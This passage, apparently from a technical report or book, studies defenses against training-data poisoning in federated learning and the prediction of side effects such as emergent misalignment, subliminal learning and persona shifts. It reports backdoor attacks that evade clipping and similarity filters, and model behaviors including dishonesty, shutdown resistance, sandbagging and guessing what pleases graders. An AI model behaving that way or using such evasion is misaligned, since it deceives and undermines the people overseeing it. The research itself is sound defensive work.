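Clipping, which scales down any update longer than a set limit, assumes that a harmful update has to be unusually large. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested it in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. An attacker present in every round tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping at 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but clipping at 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise, a technique from differential privacy (which mathematically bounds each participant's influence), made the limit of 5 more effective.

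The results were worse for text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time when updates were clipped. A tighter clipping limit might have lowered those rates, but it would also have shrunk more of the honest updates.

Clipping does not compare clients, so it is easier to combine with secure aggregation. The server still needs proof that each hidden update is within the limit. Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem.

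### Scoring updates against trusted data

Cao and colleagues' method, FLTrust, gives the server a small clean dataset of its own. In each round the server trains on it to produce a reference update Δ_0, and scores each client by the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

t_k = max(0, cos(Δ_k, Δ_0))

An update that points the same way as the reference scores 1, and one at a right angle or beyond scores 0. The server rescales every update to the length of Δ_0 and averages them with the scores as weights:

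g = Σ_k t_k (‖Δ_0‖/‖Δ_k‖) Δ_k / Σ_k t_k

With about 100 trusted examples, a digit classifier had a 4% error rate even when 60% of the clients were colluding attackers who knew the aggregation rule. Plain averaging had the same error rate with no attack. Neither Krum nor the median works when most clients are malicious.

FLTrust works only if the trusted examples are clean and resemble the clients' data. Its mathematical guarantee makes the stronger assumption that all clients' data come from the same distribution as the trusted set. The experiments covered images and phone motion data, not language. A set of a hundred examples, which may represent ten digits well, cannot represent everything people write on their phones.

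### Honest users who look like outliers

Suppose one of ten clients writes in a dialect that the others do not use. For a model weight that affects only a dialect word, this client sends an update of 5.0 and the others send 0. Plain averaging moves the weight by 0.5, and clipping at 2 moves it by 0.2. The median and trimmed mean give 0, and Krum picks another client's update. FLTrust would probably discount the dialect client's update unless the trusted data include the dialect. The server cannot tell from the numbers alone whether this client is honest or is planting a behavior on a rare word.

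Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how much several rules degrade a model when nobody attacks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The table also shows each rule's result in the first worked example.

| Rule | Result in the example | Accuracy with no attack | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | 86.6% | d |
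| Clipping | 0.7 | 86.6% | d |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 86.6% | d · m log m |
| Median | 1.0 | 84.2% | d · m log m |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 86.2% | d · m² |
| Krum | 1.0 | 46.9% | d · m² |

Krum loses nearly half the accuracy because it keeps one client's update and discards the rest. It also requires a lot of computation, with about 12.5 million pairs of updates to compare in a round with 5,000 clients. The other rules seem to lose almost no accuracy overall, but accuracy can still fall sharply for a small group such as the dialect speakers.

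### Can one client take over the model?

In early work, Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model replacement, in which one client trains a version of the model with a backdoor and enlarges its update so that averaging does not dilute it. One attacker chosen in one round gave the shared model 100% accuracy on the attacker's task, such as labeling cars with a certain feature as birds. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised clients were enough for the backdoor to work half the time. Attackers who could change only their training data needed 400 compromised clients for the same result.

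Shejwalkar and colleagues replied that most research assumed attackers had implausible resources. Some studies assumed that 25% of clients were compromised, which for an app with a billion installations means 250 million devices. The team considered 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who corrupt data on devices, and 0.01% for those who break into devices and alter the updates. At those levels, under plain averaging, corrupted data lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and altered updates lowered it to 82.9%. With clipping, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, accuracy fell by at most about one point.

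Random selection explains much of this. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200. If the server picks 5,000, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 39%, and with plain averaging, one compromised client may be enough to corrupt the model.

The team also tested slow poisoning over 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients compromised. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy fell by less than 5% with clipping. This is reassuring about gradual drift, but only for attacks that try to lower overall accuracy, the kind the team studied. A backdoor can leave overall accuracy unchanged, so these results do not establish how well simple defenses work against one. Sun and colleagues studied backdoors and found that they weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

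### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) supports part of each position. It describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems than repeated poisoned updates. With repeated updates, however, a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as the model keeps learning from other participants.

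Chen and colleagues retested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. The server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round, 1% to 10% of all clients were malicious, and attackers could not enlarge their updates. Clients also differed in their data, computing power and network connections. Many attacks that had looked reliable became erratic, and adding malicious clients did not always make an attack more successful. On a dataset of shopping records, one attack succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would notice.

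Several attacks still worked well on images and on two text tasks, classifying film reviews and news articles. The study used plain averaging with no defense, so it measures the risk on a typical platform rather than how well any screening rule works. Its attackers also controlled a far larger share of clients than Shejwalkar and colleagues thought realistic.

Federated fine-tuning of language models is also vulnerable to backdoor attacks. In *FedGraph* (2026), when client updates were combined by plain averaging, the attacks' average success rate rose from 38.33% to 74.83% as the poisoning rate increased. Attacks with higher poisoning rates were also easier to detect.

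FedGraph does nearly the opposite of Krum, which favors updates that lie close together. FedGraph groups updates by similarity and filters out groups whose members are too alike, because honest updates to a language model vary widely with what people write about, while attackers with a shared goal tend to send near-copies. On one task, raising the similarity threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 caught more malicious clients and rejected fewer honest ones. This method applies the search for examples that push the same way to whole clients. It can keep an honest user's update even when it resembles no one else's.

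Screening for similar updates also gives attackers a reason to make theirs less alike, and it can miss an attacker working alone. In *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that learns how honest clients' gradients relate to one another and uses those patterns to make malicious updates look legitimate. They conclude that existing defenses have critical limitations, especially when clients' texts differ.

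## Predicting side effects by reading the data

An operator who collects conversations, ratings and task records can read them before training, which the server in federated learning cannot do. Reading works well for finding examples that are harmful in themselves, but less well for predicting side effects, which are changes in behavior outside the task the training data covers.

### Content filters

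A content filter is usually a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that each example belongs to an unwanted category, such as instructions for violence. The operator sets a threshold and drops every example that scores above it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists classification and removing duplicates among the company's methods for cleaning training data.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations contain dangerous instructions, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 45 dangerous conversations and about 100 harmless ones. A lower threshold might catch the other five, but it would also discard more useful data.

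A filter that reads the data judges a text by its content, so it can miss the counterfactual effect Δ_B, which depends on what the model learns from the text. For example, each of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins was harmless on its own. At Meta, users' heart reactions introduced a bias against refusals, and a safety classifier barely reduced it.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) created ten datasets of 1,000 examples. Each dataset showed one kind of bad behavior in one field and included only examples that a safety monitor failed to flag. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on datasets of this kind still produced several kinds of bad behavior, including some that the data did not show.

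They also gave a classifier 1,000 examples. Half were harmless questions and answers, a quarter were business advice that flattered the user, and a quarter were coding answers with sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The classifier missed the sandbagging, perhaps because a deliberately weak solution can look like an honest mistake.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

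Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the best-known side effect by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. When they asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. They called this spread from a narrow flaw in the training data to broadly harmful behavior emergent misalignment.

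According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the training data paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect on the model's wider behavior was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the conversation presented insecure code as educational. A vulnerability scanner would flag the educational examples as well as the harmful ones, although only the harmful ones changed the model's wider behavior.

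*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended the experiment from code to bad advice. For each subject, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer caused misalignment, and the subtly wrong ones, which a reader is more likely to overlook, caused slightly more.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* gives baseline rates of 9.5% to 23.5% for models from three open families. A commenter on the post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* pointed to rates of only 4% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in the original work and 6% in a replication.

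Some of the variation comes from how researchers measure misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model seemed misaligned under the usual method even after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets. A manual check of the answers showed that the method had counted several types of response that it should not have. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that researchers who rely on a single misalignment rate can confuse lost ability with changed behavior, and that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one behavior. Its benchmark measures eight behaviors separately and compares each model with one fine-tuned on matched harmless data.

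Diluting bad data with good data is not a reliable remedy. *Conditional misalignment* found that a model trained on such a mixture can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. An operator who tests a coding assistant only on general questions could miss the misbehavior.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* cites a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

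### Bird names and number sequences

Some data with side effects contain nothing wrong, unlike insecure code, which is recognizably flawed. *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier cases from two lines of research.

Weird generalization occurs when a model draws a far broader lesson than its training data seem to contain. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to behave as if it were the nineteenth century. The six datasets in this line of work have side effects ranging from personas of past eras to a political slant. A fact-checker reading the bird data might object to an old name but would have no reason to expect the model to get the year wrong.

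Ye and colleagues built an 81-prompt test for the nineteenth-century persona, including questions about the current year, the fastest way to send an urgent message and the usual way to heat a home. An LLM judge gives full marks to an answer written consistently as if in the 1800s, such as one that gives the date as June 1874. An answer that convincingly seems to come from the 1920s gets half marks, and a modern answer with a few old-fashioned words gets none.

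In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait writes data that do not mention the trait, and a student model acquires it by training on those data. The researchers who discovered the effect reported 22 such datasets, made of number sequences, code or written reasoning. The traits included preferences for particular animals or trees, and misalignment. A content filter finds nothing to remove from the number sequences, because no number refers to an animal. Some deliberately poisoned data also pass filters that examine only the data.

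An operator who trains a new model on an older model's conversations may, through subliminal learning, pass on traits that nobody can find by reading those conversations. The experiments did not test this on the logs of a deployed service.

### The business training behind Claude Opus 4.7

A side effect of this general kind appeared in Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model. Part of its training focused on business skills and on resisting other agents that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and left it out when training Claude Opus 4.8.

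The change showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the troubling conduct it had seen in other recent models, but Opus 4.8 also fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. At the maximum effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the high setting, it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7.

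The two models also differed in other ways, so the gap in earnings does not isolate the effect of the removed training. Anthropic did not say how much of the dishonesty came from that training.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the removal also weakened the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic's figures give this some support. With extended reasoning on and safeguards off, single attacks in coding tasks succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7. In web browsing, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.8 (31.5%) than against Opus 4.7 (40.0%), but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not attribute either change to the removed training.

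The same training can teach a system to bargain well but do a poor job of teaching it honesty. An operator who measures only bargaining will admit the data too readily, and one who measures only honesty will discard it without knowing how much bargaining skill it would have taught.

### DSSE-1, a collection of 6,575 datasets

Before 2026, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test prediction methods properly. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, released DSSE-1, a collection of 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers. To be included, a dataset had to raise the rate of an unwanted or unusual behavior in a model fine-tuned on it. The researchers also rated how much each dataset resembled ordinary training data and how hard its effect was to guess.

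The collection covers eight behaviors:

- giving instructions for self-harm
- encouraging drunk driving
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- speaking as someone from the nineteenth century
- losing composure when a user is hostile
- preferring academic careers
- siding with an invading alien civilization

To check a dataset, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on it and then gave the model 75 to 96 prompts that tested for the behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer as 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. A dataset passed only if the average score was above the 95% confidence interval for the original model. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 72% passed.

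Many of the datasets look ordinary. One contains requests for help with a résumé, a trip to Tokyo and a story about a golden retriever. The model trained on it answered a question about a superior alien civilization by calling resistance "a moral failure". Another consists of everyday questions, but the model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

Ye and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-5.6 to read each dataset and pick its side effect from the list of eight. All three chose wrongly for 20% of the datasets. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 was allowed four guesses without a list, and for 19% of the datasets no guess was correct. The team had favored datasets that were hard for LLM readers to judge, so these figures do not show how often a reader would misjudge ordinary data.

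### Do the side effects carry over to other models?

Nobody could predict a side effect from the text alone if it depended on one model's peculiarities, so Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset. Two were small Llama models and three were larger versions of Qwen3, the largest with 14 billion weights.

In 72% of cases, the dataset raised the behavior significantly in all five models. The figure was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona and 55% for encouraging drunk driving. More than 90% of the datasets worked on the Llama models, and 82% on the largest Qwen model.

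The side effects that were hardest to predict carried over to other models less often. When all three GPT-5.6 readers had missed the side effect, 53% of the datasets affected all five models, compared with 84% when the readers had identified it correctly. The most surprising effects may therefore depend more on the model, which would limit what any reader can learn from the data alone.

### What 86% accuracy means

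Ye and colleagues also asked 25 machine learning researchers to read datasets from a sample of 64 and choose each one's side effect from the list of eight. Each researcher read nine datasets, including an obvious case to check attention. Four failed the check, leaving 21 people and 168 predictions. They saw ten examples at first and could open all 150. The median time was 2.6 minutes.

With eight options, a random guess would normally be right 12.5% of the time. After the study, the team discovered that most datasets caused several of the eight behaviors and decided to accept any of them as correct, which raised the score for random guessing to 50%. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way if the trials were independent, so they did better than chance, but not by much. They scored 24 points above chance on the datasets that the LLM readers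 found easiest and 5 points above chance on the hardest.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right in 86% of trials, but it named the behavior that the dataset was meant to produce in only 57%. Otherwise it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which accounted for most of its other correct answers. In the study, 67% of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown. Someone who always gave that answer, without reading any examples, would therefore have been right for about two thirds of the datasets, which is more than the human researchers achieved.

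A score of 86% should therefore be compared with 67% as well as 50%. Counting only the intended behavior gives a clearer result, with the model at 57%, the researchers at 21%, and chance at 12.5%. The frontier model learned something from the data that most experts missed, but it was wrong in 43% of trials.

The shutdown result may also have little to do with what the datasets contain. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on their data makes a model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with a standard disclaimer. If almost any fine-tuning has this effect, the result should not count against a particular dataset. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless data would show whether the effect comes from a dataset's content or from fine-tuning in general.

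Every dataset in the study had at least one of the eight side effects, so the study could not measure false alarms. Operators face a harder task, because most of their data may be harmless and they have no list of possible side effects. Using a larger model to read the data may not help, since larger models were not reliably better at predicting side effects.

The datasets also differ from production data. They are synthetic and small, their effects are often modest, and the tests cover only single answers. Some datasets did not produce the same effect when the team trained on them again. An extended version, DSSE-1.1, covers 18 behaviors and uses a stricter selection rule.

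### Training a forecaster

Chen and colleagues addressed the false-alarm problem by building a benchmark that includes many cases in which nothing goes wrong. Published in September 2026, it has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given misbehavior.

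The datasets include the ten that evaded a safety monitor, six sets of harmless questions and answers, and 16 from two real collections of training conversations. In most of the 16, added bad examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

To determine which side effects occurred, the team fine-tuned the models and gave them multiple-choice questions. In one, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad option praises the plan. There are 200 questions for each misbehavior, and each model answered every question 20 times. The behavior measure B is the share of answers in which the model picked the bad option. A case counts as positive if B rises significantly and by more than it typically does in that model after harmless fine-tuning. This last condition accounts for general shifts like the one that complicated the shutdown results in DSSE-1.

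The best forecaster works in four steps:

1. An LLM auditor, GPT-5, samples about 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns.
2. An LLM reader uses the report to score how consistently the data pushes toward each misbehavior. The system averages five such readings.
3. The system looks up how often the misbehavior appeared in earlier training runs, and measures how often the target model already picks the bad option.
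4. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past cases, turns these signals into a probability.

The formula is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₀ + w₁r + w₂c + w₃s + w₄m

Here r is the misbehavior's past frequency, c is the score for that misbehavior, s is the dataset's highest score for any misbehavior, and m is the model's rate before training. The team fitted the weights w on 12 weaker models, then tested the forecaster on five stronger models and on datasets not used in the fitting. This resembles the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants to train a new one.

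Two measures summarize the results. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative), so lower is better. About 22% of the test cases were positive, and the last row of the table shows the score for forecasting 22% every time.

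| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Four signals and the fitted formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Inkling, an open model, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling, trained on its own written reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling without this training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| 22% every time | 0.5 | 0.172 |

The 17 frontier models did poorly when the team showed them 100 examples and asked for a forecast, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. The target model scored 0.448 when asked to predict its own behavior, which is worse than guessing. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the four signals, it ranked cases nearly as well as the formula, but its probabilities were so far off that predicting 22% for every case would have had a better Brier score.

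On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the best forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both kinds, then in a set of 1,000 cases with 220 positives, it would catch about 153 positives, miss 67, and raise about 236 false alarms. Only about 39% of its warnings would be correct. This may be good enough to choose which batches to inspect more closely, but not to accept or reject data automatically.

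The formula also gave much more weight to s, the dataset's worst score overall, than to c, the score for the misbehavior in question. The forecaster is therefore better at predicting that a dataset will cause misbehavior in general than at predicting which kind. It would probably do worse on data such as old bird names, which contain no bad pattern for the auditor to report.

### From forecasts to filters

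A forecast for a whole dataset does not identify which examples would cause the predicted side effects. An operator could estimate Δ_B for a group of examples by comparing forecasts with and without that group, but for a small group the difference could easily be smaller than the forecaster's error.

Chen and colleagues also gave the forecast and its reasoning to a classifier, which read each example and decided whether to drop it. In the mixture with flattering advice and sandbagged code, this extra information helped the classifier find more of the bad examples.

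The team then applied the method to 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. They trained four models on the filtered data. On the multiple-choice tests, forecast-based filtering led to the smallest increase in misbehavior in all four models, although an ordinary classifier tied with it in one. Its results were mixed compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

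The advantage was also unclear in longer conversations. The team tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one model probes another for bad behavior. The misbehavior score rose by 0.09 after forecast-based filtering, 0.12 after ordinary filtering and 0.13 with no filtering, but the margins of error overlapped. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, so it may be predicting how a model answers such tests more than how it behaves in use.

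All of these experiments used datasets of 1,000 examples and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Nobody has established that the method works for reinforcement learning on live feedback. In that setting, the reward attached to an example can matter more than its text, as Cursor's broken tool calls showed.

### What a reader costs

When Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. At those prices, reading a 2,000-token conversation costs 1 cent, and writing a 100-token verdict adds a quarter of a cent.

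| Conversations | Cost of reading all of them once |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0125 |
| 10,000 | $125 |
| 1 million | $12,500 |
| 10 million | $125,000 |

Instructions to the reader and any written reasoning would add to this cost, while a smaller model would reduce it. The $125 for the 10,000 conversations in the earlier coding assistant example is a minor expense. But a loop like Cursor's gathers billions of tokens per cycle, and each billion would cost $5,000 in input alone. With a cycle every five hours, every billion tokens gathered per cycle would add $24,000 a day.

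Sampling takes much less work, and developers already use it at scale. While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic had Opus 4.7 summarize several hundred thousand transcripts of the new model's behavior and rate how concerning they were. In roughly one episode in a thousand, the new model tried to guess what would please a grader, at odds with what the task was meant to achieve. That review looked for bad behavior that had already appeared, which is easier than predicting a side effect.

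Like random inspection by people, sampling is likely to miss a small attack in a large batch. Reading every example separately avoids this problem, but a reader that sees one conversation at a time cannot notice a pattern spread across many. An operator may need to combine a light check of every example with a more intensive reading of samples or groups.

### Are side effects ordinary and predictable?

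In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization. On their account, the more closely a prompt resembles the training data, the more strongly the model applies what it learned from that data.

One of their experiments changed the form of the data but kept the content. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for guidance. Data in the form of advice caused more misalignment than data in the form of code, and changing the format alone lowered the rate by an average of 52.5%. The usual test questions resemble requests for advice, which fits their explanation. A filter based only on content would treat both versions alike.

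*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar structure, and when the prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that answer length also matters. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

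*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to give bad answers on only one subject, but that the general solution of giving bad answers everywhere is more stable and efficient. This may explain why narrow data have broad effects, since training would tend toward the general solution unless something in the data discouraged it.

These findings help explain side effects, but they do not yet give an operator a way to find an unknown one. Li and colleagues started with datasets already known to cause misalignment and predicted which prompts would bring it out. Their measure of harm is also rough, since the LLM judge's scores correlated only at about 0.6 with human ratings. They based their predictions on the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input, rather than on reading the text. Activations can show similarities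 between prompts that a reader would not notice.

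## Predicting side effects from the model's activations

The effect of training data depends on the model being trained as well as on what the text means. Several methods therefore run the candidate data through the current model without training it. They use the model's activations, or the probabilities it assigns to the text, to estimate which way training would shift it. A system's operator normally has access to these values, but an outside auditor may not.

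### Directions in activation space

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in this space, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the output shows the trait.

To find a direction, researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that do not. They can get both from one model by giving it contrasting prompts, such as an instruction to flatter the user and an instruction to be frank. They then average the activations in each group and subtract:

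v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Here h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer. Suppose the layer had only two numbers. If flattering answers average (3, 1) and frank ones average (1, 1), then the difference is v = (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. The projection of a text onto v, h·v/‖v‖, is how far its activations extend in that direction. A text with activations (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5.

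Adding v to the activations while the model answers usually strengthens the trait, and subtracting v weakens it. This is called steering, and v is called a steering vector. Steering also tests whether the direction affects the output or is only correlated with it.

There is some evidence that training pushes models along such directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that, in two open models, the instruction that gave the teacher its trait acted much like a single steering vector, and the student's behavior came from learning a vector that pointed in a similar direction.

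Directions can also last through a lot of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions taken from early versions of the model OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished chat model. An operator may therefore not need new directions after every small update. The existing directions do need occasional checks, because Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) that a refusal direction lost some of its effect on a model they had steered during training.

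### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as dishonesty. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2025 and proposed using it to flag suspicious data before fine-tuning. The screening measure is the projection difference:

P = (1/n) Σ_i [h(x_i, y_i) − h(x_i, y′_i)] · v/‖v‖

Here x_i is a training prompt, y_i is the answer in the training data, and y′_i is the answer the current model gives to the same prompt. In the two-number example, if training answers average (2.5, 4) and the model's own answers average (1.2, 0.5), the projection difference is 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. The second number differs more, but it doesn't affect the result because it is unrelated to flattery.

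Subtracting the model's own answers removes the effect of the prompt, since a question about fraud may produce unusual activations whatever the answer. The difference also reflects what the model still has to learn, because training on an answer it would already give teaches it little.

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 work reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. The projection difference is meant to predict that movement before fine-tuning. It can be computed for a single example (n = 1), so an operator can use it to rank conversations. Most of the computation goes into generating one new answer per example, and each extra trait then takes only one more multiplication.

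The projection difference can miss changes when the data are logs from a deployed system, because the model itself wrote the answers. If y_i and y′_i come from the same model, the difference will be close to zero on average, even when training on users' ratings of those answers would change the model a great deal. An operator could instead compare highly rated answers with poorly rated ones.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested persona vectors on data with false but harmless content. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, the data's projections onto vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a readiness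 to manipulate others) also rose with the level of wrongness. These projections came from the model before fine-tuning, so they would have given a useful warning.

In a second, harder test, the researchers made two datasets for each of 12 facts from recent news, both teaching the same false version. They produced one by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other by describing to the model a world in which it was true. They removed these prompts before training. The first kind of dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two kinds had similar projections on every trait.

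Both did score higher than matched data with the true facts, notably for hallucination and dishonesty. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, so the activations contained a signal that it missed. That signal could identify false data but not predict how much harm the data would do. It also depended on subtracting the matched true data, which an operator would not normally have.

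Misalignment was related to how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training, with a correlation of 0.96 across the 12 facts for the first kind of dataset. An operator can measure this only on a trained copy. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, the probability the untrained model assigned to the false answers also predicted misalignment well, and it can be measured before training. The lower this probability was, the more misaligned the model became. This measure could not distinguish between the paired datasets, because both taught the same falsehood to the same model.

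These results matter for any system that learns new facts, because a true update about a changed fact also contradicts what the model has learned, and a persona vector for dishonesty might therefore flag it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test events after the model's training cutoff.

### Manipulating Data Features

Manipulating Data Features (MDF) uses the data's own average as the direction, so nobody has to build a vector for a trait. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, describe four steps:

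1. Run each of the n training examples through the untrained model and record the activations h_i at the last token, which can reflect all the text before it.
2. Average them: h̄ = (1/n) Σ_i h_i.
3. Ask the model the test questions, and add a multiple of this average to its activations a while it answers: ã = a + α·h̄.
4. Measure B on the answers.

The researchers do this at every layer, and α sets the strength. They expect h̄ to contain the topic and format of the data along with faint traces of a hidden trait, which a large enough α should make visible.

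They tried the method on four datasets that each carried a hidden preference. People and LLMs had screened out anything related to the preferred item. B was how often the model named that item when asked for its favorite animal, place or leader. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
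| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted increases of between 7 and 13 points for all four datasets. These predictions were close for pandas and the UK, but the real change was a rise of 89 points for Reagan, 76 more than predicted, and a fall of 72 points for New York. The method therefore gave almost no information about which dataset would have a large effect. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it predicted 23.2% for pandas, and training produced 63.4%.

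Fine-tuning in general probably caused most of the fall in the New York preference, since training on ordinary data also cut it, to 0.8%. The biased data left the preference 2.6 points higher than ordinary data did. This comparison is closer to the counterfactual effect Δ_B, and the method correctly predicted the direction of the difference. But the method would still have badly misled an operator who wanted to know how the updated model would behave.

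The choice of α is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used as their prediction the result that showed the trait most strongly while the answers stayed coherent. Choosing the strongest of several results makes the method more likely to predict an increase even when the data are harmless. To compensate, they ignored changes below a threshold, but the threshold varied with the model and the task, so an operator with unfamiliar data would not know where to set it.

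The method's safety tests show how much α matters. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts. After training on harmless instructions with no safety content, the rate rose to 44.85%. The method predicted 52.10% with α = 2, but α = 1 would have given 46.90%, much closer to the actual rate. For a second dataset, which did discuss safety, subtracting the average raised the rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. Part of the predicted increase may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from the data, although adding random vectors lowered the rate.

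Four examples from the Reagan dataset were enough to reveal a trend. With α = 1, they raised the predicted preference from 9.4% to 15.6%, and 256 examples raised it to 16.6%. But every example in that dataset carried the bias, and averaging over a mixed batch dilutes the signal. If 50 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, as in the coding assistant example, they contribute only 0.5% of the average, h̄. So a small poisoning attack in a large batch could succeed while barely changing the average. Wang and colleagues left mixed data and the scoring of single examples for later work.

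On Qwen3-14B, the method took about 450 seconds on one GPU, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for training an adapter. On Gemma-3-12b-it, it took about 700 seconds, compared with 5,600 to 7,400. For Qwen3-14B, the method saves only 21 to 35 minutes. For a dataset of this size, an operator who could spare the time would learn much more by training a copy of the model and testing it.

### Concept tests on preference data

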